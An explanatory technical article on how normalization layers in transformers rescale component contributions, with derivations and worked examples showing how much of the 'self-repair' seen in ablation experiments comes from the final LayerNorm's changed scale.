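# Normalization layers as a global coupling among transformer components

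## What normalization layers do in a transformer

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes how probable every possible next token is. Normalization layers recur throughout this computation, and each one divides a vector by a measure of its size. Engineers added them because they make training faster and more stable. Rushing and Nanda (2024) note in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained models compute their answers, have often treated these layers as a technicality to approximate or ignore. But the division also couples parts of the network whose contributions would otherwise simply add up.

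### The residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Attention layers and MLP layers then alternate. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from the vectors at other positions, usually earlier ones, to the vector at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small two-layer neural network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research, has twelve layers of each type, with twelve heads in each attention layer.

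Each of these parts adds its output to the vector at its position rather than overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. They think of it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the embedding plus all the outputs so far. A component is anything that adds an output to the stream, including an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron and the embedding itself. After the last layer, the stream at one position is a sum of component outputs, $r = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$.

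A final matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, turns the stream into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, which is why many experiments report a logit difference, the gap between the scores of two candidate tokens. In outline:

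```
stream = embedding of the token
for each layer:
    stream = stream + attention heads( normalize(stream) )
    stream = stream + MLP( normalize(stream) )
logits = unembedding( normalize(stream) )
```

Without the "normalize" step in the last line, each logit would be an exact sum of terms, one per component, because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum. An analyst could then calculate any term without knowing the others.

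### The formulas and the reasons for them

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the version that GPT-2 uses, LayerNorm. For a vector $r$ with $d$ entries it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(r)=\gamma\odot\frac{r-\mu}{S}+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} r_i,\qquad S=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(r_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the entries and $S$, the scale, is their standard deviation. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The weights $\gamma$, which multiply the vector entry by entry, and the bias $\beta$ are numbers that the model learns in training. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, leaves out the mean and, in its usual form, the bias, and divides by the root mean square:

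$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r)=\gamma\odot\frac{r}{S},\qquad S=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} r_i^2}$$

For the vector (4, 2, 0, −2), LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 1, to get (3, 1, −1, −3), then divides by √5 (about 2.24) to get roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) before the learned weights are applied. RMSNorm divides the original vector by √6 and gives (1.63, 0.82, 0, −0.82). If every entry of the original doubles, $S$ doubles too and neither result changes. Both results have length 2, and in general the length is the square root of the number of entries. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe LayerNorm as three geometric steps: remove the part of the vector along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), scale what remains to length 1, and multiply by $\sqrt{d}$. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*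 (2025) proves that the output of RMSNorm is still constrained after the learned weights are applied, and always lies on an ellipsoid defined by $\gamma$ alone. The components thus share a vector of fixed length, so a longer output from one usually leaves less of it for the others.

Ba and colleagues designed LayerNorm to shorten training, especially for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. In these networks the summed inputs tend to grow or shrink at every step, until the gradients that drive learning explode or vanish. Dividing the inputs by their current size stops this growth or shrinkage. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that LayerNorm's benefit came from this rescaling and that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. In their experiments on translation, image classification and other tasks, RMSNorm, which only rescales, performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running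 time by 7 to 64 percent.

The position of the normalization layers also affects training. The original transformer normalized the stream after each addition (Post-LN). In the later Pre-LN arrangement, outlined above, each attention or MLP layer receives a normalized copy of the stream, the stream itself stays unnormalized, and a final normalization layer comes just before the unembedding. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* that gradients near the output of a simplified Post-LN transformer are large at the start of training, which makes training unstable at a high learning rate. The usual remedy is a warm-up phase with a very low learning rate. When they trained a Post-LN model to translate German to English, its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, was 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-LN models did not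 need warm-up. GPT-2 uses Pre-LN, so GPT-2 small has 25 normalization layers: two in each of its twelve blocks and the final one.

### What an analyst can fold away

Most of the LayerNorm formula causes no trouble for analysis. What comes after a normalization layer is always a multiplication by some matrix $W$, perhaps with a bias $b$, and if $x$ stands for the vector after the division, then

$$W(\gamma\odot x+\beta)+b=(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,x+(W\beta+b)$$

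An analyst can compute the new matrix and bias once, replace the old ones with them, and drop $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Interpretability researchers call this folding. Mean subtraction can be folded in too, because it is multiplication by a fixed matrix that removes the component along the all-ones direction.

The subtraction can also be done earlier. In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) adjust the matrices that produce the components' outputs so that every output has mean zero. The sum of these outputs then also has mean zero, so LayerNorm has nothing to subtract and gives the same result as RMSNorm. Using their algorithm, they found that this works for every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT, OPT, BLOOM and Phi, and the converted models ran 2 to 12 percent faster with identical outputs. The LLaMA models use RMSNorm by design.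 In most models the subtraction seems to do very little anyway. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through five LayerNorm models, and in all but GPT-2 XL the stream was on average already at right angles to the all-ones vector before normalization.

After folding, a normalization layer of either type only replaces $r$ by $r/S$. This division can't be folded into a fixed matrix, which treats every input alike, because $S$ takes a new value at each position of each text. Elhage and colleagues handle this by noting that for any one input, $S$ is only a number, which reweights everything that passes through the layer by the same factor. That is correct and is enough to describe an undisturbed run, but not a run in which an experimenter alters the stream, since $S$ then takes a different value.

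Batch normalization, an older method introduced by Ioffe and Szegedy in *Batch Normalization* (2015), does not have this problem. It computes a separate mean and variance for each entry over a batch of training examples. At inference those statistics are fixed, so the layer is a single linear transform that can be folded completely into its neighbours, and deleting part of the network does not change any divisor. Ba and colleagues had a good reason to choose differently, since they wanted no example's result to depend on the others in its batch. But they describe all the hidden units in a layer as sharing the same normalization terms, which makes the units depend on each other instead.

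### Ablation, attribution and self-repair

To find out what a component contributes, researchers often ablate it by replacing its output during a run and observing how the logits change. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the results noisy, and suggested this was likely because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average output as if it were a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on an unrelated text.

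Direct logit attribution (DLA) needs no intervention at all. It takes the component's output $c$ from the clean run, the run that nobody has interfered with, and calculates how much that output adds to the logit of a token $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c)=\frac{W_U[t]\cdot c}{S}$$

where $W_U[t]$ is the row of the unembedding for that token (with the learned weights folded in) and $S$ is the clean run's final scale. Summed over all components, these values give the model's actual logit, apart from a constant. The direct effect (DE) is the drop in the logit when one subtracts $c$ from the final residual stream and normalizes again:

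$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=W_U[t]\cdot\mathrm{LN}(r)-W_U[t]\cdot\mathrm{LN}(r-c)$$

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions of DLA and DE and treats DLA as an approximation to DE. The formulas differ only in that DE recomputes the scale, while DLA keeps the original. The literature uses the names inconsistently. Rushing and Nanda measure what they call the "direct effect" with the original scale, so their results describe DLA, not DE.

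Self-repair is the part of an ablated component's DLA that fails to show up as lost output. Rushing and Nanda measure it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$$

with both changes running from the clean run to the ablated one. Their example is a head with a DLA of 0.5 on the correct token. Resample ablation brings the head's DLA to about zero, so one expects the logit to fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The quantity is a remainder, and nothing in its definition settles where the 0.3 came from. A later head that changed its output would produce it, and so would a smaller final scale.

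### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found self-repair by accident while tracing how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified 26 attention heads that carry out most of the task, including three Name Mover Heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. To check that they had missed no copies of these heads, they knocked out all three at once. The logit difference between the two names fell by only 5 percent because other heads had taken over. They named the eight with the largest influence after the knockout Backup Name Mover Heads. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy.

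That guess failed as a general explanation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as its DLA would suggest, since later layers also lose that layer's output. For most layers and prompts, it did less. In their examples, an attention layer downstream of the ablated one contributed more to the favoured token than it had in the intact model, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.

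Both teams looked for the repair in later components and set normalization aside. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that their measurements of the heads' outputs are not properly scaled because of the final LayerNorm, and they list the effect of layer norms among the things they do not understand. McGrath and colleagues held the normalization factor constant when they computed each layer's contribution, so that the contributions would add up. Rushing and Nanda, who tested single heads on ordinary text, were the first to count the final normalization itself as a source of self-repair.

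Their suspicion was reasonable, because one component can affect many of the divisors. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small adds its output to the stream before 24 of the 25 normalization layers. Each of those layers computes its scale from a sum that includes the head's output, then divides the outputs of all the other components by that scale. Baroni and colleagues, who later removed the layers from GPT-2 by fine-tuning, observe that each component affects almost every component downstream of it through the scale. If removing the head lowers a scale from $S$ to $S'$, whatever remains in the stream at that point enters the next computation larger by the factor $S/S'$, even though no other component has yet changed its output. The logits reflect only the total effect, which combines this enlargement with any real compensation by later heads.

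## Calculating how removing one component rescales the others

In an appendix to their paper, Rushing and Nanda calculate this enlargement for a head whose output goes straight to the final normalization. The last-layer heads in Pythia, a family of open models, meet this condition. Each Pythia layer runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel on the same input, so no later head or MLP reads the output of a last-layer head. If ablating that head produces self-repair, only the final scale can have caused it.

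### The formula

Let $r$ be the final residual stream in the clean run, $S$ its scale, and $u$ the unembedding row for some token, with the learned weights folded in. The token's clean logit is

$$\ell=\frac{u\cdot r}{S}$$

Ablation changes the head's output by some vector $\Delta h$. The stream becomes $r+\Delta h$, the scale becomes $S'$, and the new logit is

$$\ell'=\frac{u\cdot(r+\Delta h)}{S'}=\frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{u\cdot r}{S}+\frac{u\cdot\Delta h}{S}\right)$$

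The second step only multiplies and divides by $S$, but it makes both terms in the bracket familiar. One is the clean logit. The other is the change in the head's DLA, because DLA always uses the clean scale. With $g=S/S'$ for the scale ratio, $\ell'=g(\ell+\Delta\mathrm{DLA})$, and subtracting $\ell$ gives Rushing and Nanda's result:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=(g-1)\,\ell+g\,\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$$

Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in DLA, so one more subtraction yields

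$$\text{self-repair}=(g-1)(\ell+\Delta\mathrm{DLA})$$

The bracketed term is the logit that an analyst would predict from DLA alone. If $g$ is 1.02, the rescaling adds 2 percent of that prediction. A $g$ below 1 shrinks the predicted logit toward zero, and a $g$ above 1 makes a negative logit more negative.

Under zero ablation the head's DLA drops to nothing, so $\Delta\mathrm{DLA}=-\mathrm{DLA}$. The stream becomes $r-h$, where $h$ is the head's clean output, and the fall in the logit is then by definition the direct effect, DE. Hence

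$$\text{self-repair}=-\mathrm{DE}-(-\mathrm{DLA})=\mathrm{DLA}-\mathrm{DE}$$

For a head of this kind, the difference counts as "repair" only because DLA holds the scale fixed. An analyst who had started from DE would have predicted the fall exactly and found nothing to explain. Baroni and colleagues compared DLA and DE in GPT-2 and found that the gap between them is not negligible.

The derivation leaves out LayerNorm's bias $\beta$, which adds a constant to each logit after the division, so $g$ does not multiply it. Leaving it out introduces very little error. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) traced the error in a similar calculation for GPT-2 XL to this bias and found that the error stayed below 0.004 logits.

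### A worked example

Suppose the clean logit of the correct token is 12, the head's DLA on it is 1.0, and zero ablation lowers the scale from 10 to 9.8. DLA alone predicts a new logit of 11. But $g$ is 10/9.8, about 1.020, so the actual new logit is 11 × 1.020, about 11.22. The logit falls by about 0.78 instead of 1.0. The missing 0.22 is self-repair, although no component responded to the ablation.

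The repair depends mostly on the size of the whole logit and very little on the head's own contribution to it. Ablating another head with the same effect on the scale but a DLA of only 0.1 would produce slightly more repair, about 0.24, so the logit would rise by 0.14. In this example, the logit rises whenever the ablated head's DLA is below 0.24. Rushing and Nanda saw logits rise when they zero-ablated a last-layer head of Pythia-160M on tokens where its DLA was positive.

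Multiplying a logit by $g$ requires a meaningful zero point, which raw logits lack. Suppose the unembedding lowered every logit in the clean run by 20, through a part of the stream that the head does not affect. The probabilities would be the same, but the clean logit would be −8, the prediction after ablation −9, and the "repair" about −0.18. Rushing and Nanda avoid this by centering the logits at each position so that their average is zero. Positive self-repair then means that the token has gained relative to the average token.

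Most experiments compare two candidate tokens, and rescaling has a much smaller effect on the difference between their logits. If the second token's clean logit is 8, the gap between the two is 4, and the rescaling adds only (1.020 − 1) × 4, or about 0.08. Rushing and Nanda give this shortcut, $(g-1)(\ell_a-\ell_b)$, in another appendix. It leaves out the change in DLA, so it is exact only if the head had contributed equally to both tokens. If the head had added 1.0 to the first token and nothing to the second, the gap after removing it would be 3 and the rescaling would add about 0.06. The amount grows with the gap, and Rushing and Nanda point out that two logits can differ by 10 or more. A ratio of 1.02 then adds 0.2 or more, a fair fraction of a typical head's DLA.

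Multiplying all the centered logits by $g$ changes the probabilities in the same way as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to $1/g$. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and the leading token becomes more probable relative to the others. A logit gap of 4 between the top two tokens makes the first about 55 times as probable as the second, and a gap of 4.08 makes it about 59 times as probable.

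### When the scale falls

So far the fall from 10 to 9.8 has been an assumption. Whether the scale really falls depends on the angle between the head's output and the rest of the stream. If every component's output has mean zero, as an analyst can arrange by folding, $S$ is just the length $|r|$ divided by $\sqrt d$. The scale ratio is then the old length over the new one. Zero ablation subtracts $h$, and the squared length becomes

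$$|r-h|^2=|r|^2-2\,h\cdot r+|h|^2$$

Removing a head's output $h$ from the stream $r$ makes the stream shorter exactly when $h\cdot r$ exceeds $|h|^2/2$, or equivalently, when the cosine between $h$ and $r$ exceeds $|h|/(2|r|)$. For a stream of length 100 and a head output of length 10, the threshold is a cosine of 0.05. The table shows one case below this threshold and two above it, with how much each would add to a predicted logit of 11.

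| Cosine between $h$ and $r$ | Head's output compared with the rest of the stream | New length | $g$ | Added to a logit of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | partly opposed | 100.5 | 0.995 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | at right angles | 99.5 | 1.005 | +0.06 |
| 0.3 | in agreement | 97.5 | 1.026 | +0.29 |

In the second column, a cosine of 0 means that $h$ is at right angles to $r$, which already includes $h$. The head's output must therefore point slightly against the sum of the other components' outputs. If it is instead at right angles to that sum, then $h\cdot r=|h|^2$, which in this example gives a cosine of 0.1. By Pythagoras's theorem, removing the head then shortens the stream a little, so we should expect zero ablation to amplify the other components somewhat even when the head has nothing to do with them. The scale rises only if the head was cancelling part of their output.

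Other kinds of ablation replace the output instead of just removing it. If resample ablation substitutes an output $h'$ that is also 10 long and at right angles to the rest of the stream, it adds 100 to the squared length. The ratio for the unrelated head is then exactly 1, while for the head in agreement it falls only from 1.026 to 1.021. The substitute raises the norm enough to cancel the amplification that comes from length alone, but it can't restore the agreement. Rushing and Nanda argue that the substitute will not raise the norm again because it is unlikely to align with the stream, but this isn't strictly true, since a substitute at right angles to the stream still adds length. Mean ablation usually falls between removing the output and resampling it, because an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than they are and so puts back less length, although it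 may also agree with whatever part of the stream is the same on every text.

The amplification in their resample experiments must therefore come mainly from heads that agree with the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda give a plausible reason why many do. They mostly study the tokens on which a head's DLA is highest. There, the head strongly predicts the correct token, and other components probably do too. They all write along the correct token's unembedding direction, so their outputs have positive dot products with each other. Selecting for high DLA thus also selects for agreement between components and for a large correct logit, which the rescaling can amplify.

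Measurements on a much larger model agree with this, at least for late layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025) computed the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B. The cosine was negative in much of the first half, meaning that those layers tended to erase existing content. It became positive around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened existing directions. These are averages over whole layers on ten grade-school mathematics problems, so a single head may well behave differently. But they suggest that zero-ablating a late component will usually lower the scale, while ablating one that erases content can raise the scale and so weaken everything that remains.

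### Heads that other components read

Most heads are not in the last layer of a Pythia model, and ablating them changes what later components write. The derivation still works if $\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$ becomes a sum over every component whose output changed, including the ablated head:

$$\ell'=g\Big(\ell+\sum_i\Delta\mathrm{DLA}_i\Big)$$

Self-repair then has two parts. The changes in the later components' DLA make up one, and the final normalization contributes $(g-1)(\ell+\sum_i\Delta\mathrm{DLA}_i)$.

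Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues use an exact accounting of this kind for the IOI task. They ablate the heads that retrieve the correct name and write the resulting fall in the logit difference as

$$H=D-R-B-N$$

$D$ is the removed contribution. $R$ is the change in copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict and lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the remaining change, which these fixed-scale contributions don't account for. By the formula above, $N$ is $g-1$ times the surviving logit difference, apart from the small bias error. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits, of which $B$ supplied 0.51 and $R$ 0.32, so $N$ was about 0.14. Beyond about 140 ablated heads, $N$ turned slightly negative, although the logit difference stayed positive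 on average. The most likely explanation is that the final scale had risen above its clean value by then, though an average over many prompts can hide other combinations of scale and logit difference.

However, $N$ covers only the final normalization layer. That layer multiplies every surviving contribution by the same $g$, and only a matrix multiplication follows it, so the surviving contributions to the logits are scaled by $g$ too. An earlier normalization layer also multiplies everything that survives in the stream by one number, but only in the copy it passes to an attention or MLP layer, whose output does not simply scale by that number.

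An attention head scores a pair of positions by taking the dot product of a query computed at one and a key computed at the other. If the scale ratio is 1.02 at both positions, the scores rise by about 4 percent, ignoring biases. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, so two scores that were originally 3 and 1 now give weights of 0.89 and 0.11 instead of 0.88 and 0.12. The head therefore attends slightly more sharply, and the vector it moves from each position is also 2 percent larger.

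Each neuron in an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function (GELU in GPT-2) to its input. A neuron with an input of 1 outputs 0.841, and increasing that input by 2 percent increases the output by 2.6 percent. For a neuron with an input of −1, the same 2 percent increase in magnitude makes the output about 1 percent smaller in magnitude. The neurons' biases, which do not grow with the layer's input, also cause the outputs to change by different proportions. The layer's total output therefore changes direction as well as length.

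These altered outputs then enter the stream, and DLA measures them as changes in the later components' contributions. In Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues' accounting, they would appear under $B$ or $R$, mixed with those components' responses to the missing information. For this reason, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a paper on finding backup heads in GPT-2 small, treats the rescaling at all the LayerNorms as a separate channel. The formula for the final normalization can't separate the effects of this rescaling from the responses to missing information.

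### Small changes and the derivative

Many attribution methods do not ablate anything. They use gradients, which describe how the output responds to a very small change, so it matters how normalization responds to one. Let $\delta$ be a small change in the stream. It changes $r/S$ directly, by $\delta/S$, and also through the scale, which grows by the fraction $r\cdot\delta/|r|^2$. Together,

$$\Delta\!\left(\frac{r}{S}\right)\approx\frac{1}{S}\left(\delta-\frac{r\cdot\delta}{|r|^2}\,r\right)$$

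The subtracted term is the part of $\delta$ that lies along $r$. A change that only lengthens the stream therefore has no effect, because the scale grows in proportion, while a change at right angles to the stream passes through, divided by $S$. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, writes the same derivative for RMSNorm as $\sqrt d/|r|$ times a projection that removes the stream's direction. For LayerNorm, *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) gives a version that also removes the all-ones direction.

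Setting $\delta=-h$ gives an approximation for ablating a head:

$$\Delta\text{logit}\approx-\mathrm{DLA}+\ell\,\frac{h\cdot r}{|r|^2}$$

So to a first approximation, self-repair is the clean logit times the head's relative length times the cosine. This formula shows which quantities matter, but it is inaccurate. For the three heads in the table, with a clean logit of 12 and a DLA of 1.0, it gives 0, 0.12 and 0.36, where the exact values are −0.05, 0.06 and 0.29. The errors arise because it ignores $|h|^2$ and treats the logit as if the head were still contributing to it. They are already significant when the output is a tenth as long as the stream, and the outputs of whole blocks can be far longer. *READ* (2026), which attributes the outputs of a video classifier, reports that the median block moves the residual stream by 23.8 percent of its length and the first block by 97 percent. It therefore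 averages the gradient along the path from the stream before the block to the stream after it.

If an analyst multiplies the gradient of a logit by each component's output and adds up the results, the sum is the gradient times $r$. This is zero for every logit, because normalization cancels any change along $r$. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) observed this as a "relevance collapse" when it propagated such attributions through LayerNorm, and found that the loss of relevance is worst when the constant $\epsilon$ is small compared with the variance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls the interaction between components zero-sum, which is literally true for gradients at the final normalization. Treating the scale as a constant removes the projection from the gradient, and the same calculation then gives the DLA values, which do add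 up to the logit.

The importance of the projection depends on the question. Everett removed it from small networks of width 256 at the start of training and found that it accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the gradient's full rank, roughly one direction in 256. In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) searched language models for directions that correspond to particular predictions, with and without LayerNorm's derivative, and the two versions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. They also prove that the derivative should barely turn a randomly chosen direction in a high-dimensional space. In the video classifier, however, the projection removed 32 to 44 percent of the direction in which the classifier reads the stream.

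Part of the explanation may be that a classifier's readout direction is far from random, since training has pushed the stream towards it. But even a small change of direction can matter for a logit. In GPT-2 small the normalized stream always has length $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28, so a cosine of only 0.06 with the readout direction produces a logit of 1.7 for every unit of that direction's length. The projection removes the part of $u$ along $r$, which produces the entire logit. Ignoring the derivative of LayerNorm is therefore safe when finding a direction, but not when predicting how an ablation will change the score.

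### Which components can move the scale

Removing an output of length $|h|$ cannot change the stream's length by more than $|h|$, so a component's direct effect on a scale is limited by its length relative to the stream's at that point. The stream's length changes with depth. Everett finds that in a Pre-LN network at the start of training, it grows roughly with the square root of depth, because each block adds an output of about the same size, nearly at right angles to the existing stream. Trained language models often show faster growth. In GPT-2 XL, the stream's length rises by about 4.5 percent per layer over most of the network's 48 layers, increasing almost fivefold between layers 5 and 41. If the stream has length 100 at layer 5, removing an output of length 10 can change its length there by up to 10 percent. By layer 41, the stream is about 490 long, and removing the same output can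 directly change its length by at most about 2 percent.

Normalization is probably one reason the stream grows. Later components read only the normalized copy, which carries no direct information about the stream's length. To erase an old output, a component would have to write the negative of that output at the right length, which is hard without that information. Writing new outputs that are a little larger than the old ones is easier, and the old ones then matter less after each division.

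In some of the Pythia and GPT-Neo models, the norm falls again in the later layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grew rapidly but the layers' outputs did not keep pace. Relative to the stream, the outputs stayed fairly steady in size through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. They suggest that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages the later layers' weights from growing enough to compensate for the larger stream.

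The components with the largest direct effect on the final scale are therefore usually in the last few layers, where outputs are large and not yet outweighed by later ones. Rushing and Nanda found one last-layer head in Pythia-160M whose zero ablation reduced the norm of the final stream by around 5 percent, which they say is unsurprising given the exponential growth of the norm. An early head has its largest direct effect on the scales of the first few layers, where the stream's norm is still small. It can still change the final scale by a large amount, but only by changing what later components write.

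## Measuring how much self-repair comes from the final normalization

An analyst who knows the scale ratio can calculate the rescaling exactly. It takes measurements on real models to find how far the ratio departs from 1 and how much of their self-repair this explains. Rushing and Nanda presented the first such measurements at ICML 2024. They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair.

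### Single heads on ordinary text

The earlier evidence for self-repair came from narrow sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues used IOI sentences, and McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts about facts and ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time on The Pile, the large and varied text collection used to train the Pythia models. Self-repair is more surprising in this case because ablating one head disturbs the model much less than ablating a layer. They tested seven models: Pythia with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. In most experiments they used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for the others.

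For each head, Rushing and Nanda recorded the centered logit of the correct next token and the head's DLA on that token, then resample-ablated the head and recorded the logit again. A head contributes almost nothing to the correct logit on most tokens, and an average over all text would mostly reflect those tokens. They therefore kept only the 2 percent of tokens on which each head's DLA was highest, or 20,000 out of a million. Their main results describe each head on the tokens where it most strongly supports the correct answer, rather than on typical text.

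On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of all the models showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, so ablating the head still lowered the logit, but by less than the head's DLA. For some early heads, ablation lowered the logit by more than their DLA, presumably because later components depended on their output. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and do not count it as self-repair, although it enters the same formula with a negative sign.

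The averages don't show how much self-repair varies between tokens. For four heads in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted the DLA against the change in the logit on 5,000 individual tokens. Two of the heads looked repaired on average, but their points were widely scattered. On some tokens the repair exceeded the DLA, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. The other two heads, L20H14 (layer 20, head 14, both counted from zero) and L23H1, showed no clear relation between DLA and the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clean explanation.

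However, L23H1 is in the last layer of a Pythia model, so no later component can respond to its removal. Its points can depart from the simple prediction only because the substitute output has some DLA of its own or because the final scale has changed. Some of the noise in these plots must therefore come from the ablation method and the normalization.

### The normalization term as a remainder

To divide self-repair among its causes, Rushing and Nanda calculated the DLA of every later head and MLP layer in both runs, always with the clean scale. The changes in these values show how much the later components themselves responded. Whatever self-repair is left over must come from the final normalization, since earlier normalization layers affect the logits only through the later components:

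$$\text{self-repair}=\sum_{\text{later heads}}\Delta\mathrm{DLA}+\sum_{\text{later MLPs}}\Delta\mathrm{DLA}+\text{normalization term}$$

Suppose a head has a DLA of 0.8 on a token whose clean logit is 10, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. Total self-repair is 0.5. If the later heads' DLA rises by 0.1 in total and the later MLP layers' by 0.2, the normalization term is the remaining 0.2. The fixed-scale contributions add up to 9.5 while the model's actual logit is 9.7, so the scale ratio is 9.7/9.5, or about 1.021.

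McGrath and colleagues estimated that when they ablated a layer in the middle of the network, later attention and MLP layers together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. They added up the changes in those layers without a normalization term, so the figure doesn't include any contribution from the final scale. It also can't be added to Rushing and Nanda's percentages, because those come from single heads on different text.

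For a more direct comparison, Rushing and Nanda also ablated a head, held the outputs of all later components at their clean values, and let only the scale change. The logit fell noticeably less than when they held the scale fixed too. This shows that the scale alone can cause repair, but the amount need not match the remainder in the accounting above, because the test leaves out how the later components' new outputs affect the scale in an ordinary ablated run. If a backup head writes nearly the same vector as the ablated head did, the stream regains its length and the normalization term almost disappears, even though the test with frozen outputs would still show a clear effect.

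The normalization term, plotted in logits for every head, was significant in the later layers. These plots cover the three Pythia and three GPT-2 models, but not Llama-7B, the only model of the seven that uses RMSNorm. Rushing and Nanda note that the mechanism applies to RMSNorm in the same way. The mathematics supports this, but the plots do not show how large the effect is in a model with RMSNorm.

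### Heads with nothing after them

The last layer of Pythia-160M is the cleanest test because normalization is the only term that contributes to self-repair there. Rushing and Nanda ablated one of its heads, L11H2, in three ways on a million tokens and compared the final normalization scales on the 2 percent of tokens with the highest direct logit attribution.

| Ablation of L11H2 | Selected tokens with a scale ratio above 1 |
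|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

The geometry predicts this order, since zero ablation puts no length back into the stream and resample ablation usually puts back the most. The ratios were close to 1, with the histogram running only from 0.96 to 1.06. Even a ratio of 1.02 matters, though, because the heads' own contributions are also small. Rushing and Nanda say that in many models a DLA above 1 counts as significant, and that it rarely reaches 4.

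Under resample ablation, the ratio did not exceed 1 on about 9 percent of the selected tokens. Where the ratio was below 1 and the predicted logit was positive, normalization added to the loss instead of repairing it. L11H2 is not a typical head, because Rushing and Nanda chose it to demonstrate the phenomenon well. Removing this head usually lowers the final scale, but the percentages do not measure how common such heads are.

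Zero-ablating a head in the same layer, probably L11H0, can raise the correct token's logit even though the head's DLA is positive. The head is labeled L11H10 in the main text but L11H0 in the figure's title and caption, and in the appendix that reports the 5 percent fall in the stream's length. In that appendix, the fall appears even when tokens are not selected by DLA.

A fall of 5 percent is enough to explain the rise. From the formula for a last-layer head, zero ablation raises a positive logit whenever

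$$\mathrm{DLA}<\ell\left(1-\frac{S'}{S}\right)$$

If the clean logit is 12 and the scale falls by 5 percent, the threshold is 0.6. On a token where the head contributes 0.4, removing the head first lowers the logit to 11.6, and dividing by the smaller scale then raises it to about 12.2. An analyst who looked only at the ablation result would conclude that the head had lowered the correct token's logit, when its direct contribution had raised it.

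Rushing and Nanda found that the choice of ablation method does not always matter as much. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation of L11H3 changed the scale more than the other methods did, but all three methods had similar effects on another last-layer head. GPT-2 is a less clean test than Pythia because its last MLP layer takes the last attention layer's outputs as input. Ablating a head in that attention layer can therefore change the final scale both directly and by changing the MLP layer's output.

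### What the 30 percent means

The best-known number from this work is 30 percent, but Rushing and Nanda describe it as a share of two different things. In the abstract of the May 2024 preprint, they write that changes in the final scale can repair up to 30 percent of a head's "direct effect", which here means its DLA. In the introduction, they attribute up to 30 percent of the self-repair to normalization. In the ICML version, they drop the number from the abstract and write "possibly 30%" in the introduction, but still give it as a share of self-repair in the discussion.

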